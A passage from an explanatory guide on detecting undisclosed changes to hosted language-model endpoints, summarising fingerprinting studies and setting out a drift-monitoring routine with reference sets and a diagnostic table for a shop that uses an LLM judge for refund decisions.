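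The method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87, and the AUROC over all alterations was about 0.9. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 live services, the method found eight lasting changes. In one, the hosting company Together AI was sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, as it had announced in its changelog. The method needs a temperature at or near 0, so it can't work as designed with recent Claude models, which accept only a temperature of 1.

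In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) take a third approach that needs neither log probabilities nor ties. Their monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares these with the lists from an earlier batch. Like Li, they accumulate the evidence with e-values. In controlled tests, the monitor detected a new model version, a compressed copy of the same model and different server software at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

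### When a changed model gives the same verdicts

All three methods detect changes that may not matter to the shop. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm about the hosting company Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study was probably only a change in how tokens were turned into text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

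A change to the weights may have no visible effect on refunds. Suppose "approve" scores 1 point above "deny" for some request, and an update reduces the lead to 0.99. At temperature 1, the chance of approval falls from 73.1% to 72.9%. The shop would need about 800,000 verdicts in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. For a request where "approve" leads by 5 points, the same 0.01-point reduction changes the chance of approval by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

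Verdicts can also drift without triggering an alarm. These tests send only the letter "x", without the refund policy, past cases or conversation history, so they can't detect drift that comes from the shop's own prompts. They could also miss a safety filter that the provider adds for certain subjects only. The shop should re-score its reference set immediately after an alarm, and on its regular schedule otherwise.

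### A routine for the refund shop

For each request, the shop should save the time, exact prompt, reported model version, settings and verdict, along with the kind of request, the amount and any later correction by staff. If the request was one of several in a batch or conversation, the shop should also save its position. The shop also needs its dated list of changes to the policy, prompt and software.

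At the flip rate in the earlier example, a reference set of about 340 requests was enough to detect a 5-point shift in a single test. Twelve tests a year at the stricter threshold need about 600 requests. The set should contain every common kind of request, with both clear and borderline cases. Staff should label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The shop then runs the set through the judge several times to measure the baseline and the noise.

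After that, the shop replays the set once a month, at the same hour on the same weekday, with each request in its own prompt. At 200 live requests a day, this adds about 10% to the number of judgements. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and returning to the old set-up if the results get much worse. The shop should do the same after editing its policy or after an alarm from one of the cheap model checks. If it judges requests in long conversations, it also has to place some reference requests late in a conversation.

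Each week, staff decide about 50 new requests without seeing the judge's verdicts. When they find a kind of request that the reference set lacks, the shop adds examples and records a separate baseline for them.

Each month, the shop compares the new verdicts on the reference set with the first ones, and looks at the net shift as well as the flip rate. It then sets this beside the live approval rate, adjusted to the original mix of requests:

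| Adjusted live approval rate | Reference set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Steady | The requests changed, or the judge changed on cases the set lacks, or past cases or conversation history influenced it |
| Changed | Changed in the same direction | The judge changed |
| Steady | Changed | The judge and the requests changed in opposite directions, or the set doesn't resemble the live requests |

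The first row leaves several possibilities, which the shop can narrow down using the saved prompts. It sends a sample of March's prompts, unchanged, to the current judge. If the judge approves more of them than it did in March, by more than noise would explain, it has changed on cases that the reference set doesn't represent. If not, the shop takes a sample of June's prompts, removes the past cases and conversation history, and sends them to the judge. If the approval rate falls back to about 60%, the added text caused the rise. If it stays at 65%, the requests themselves have probably changed, and staff can read a few dozen from each month to find out how.
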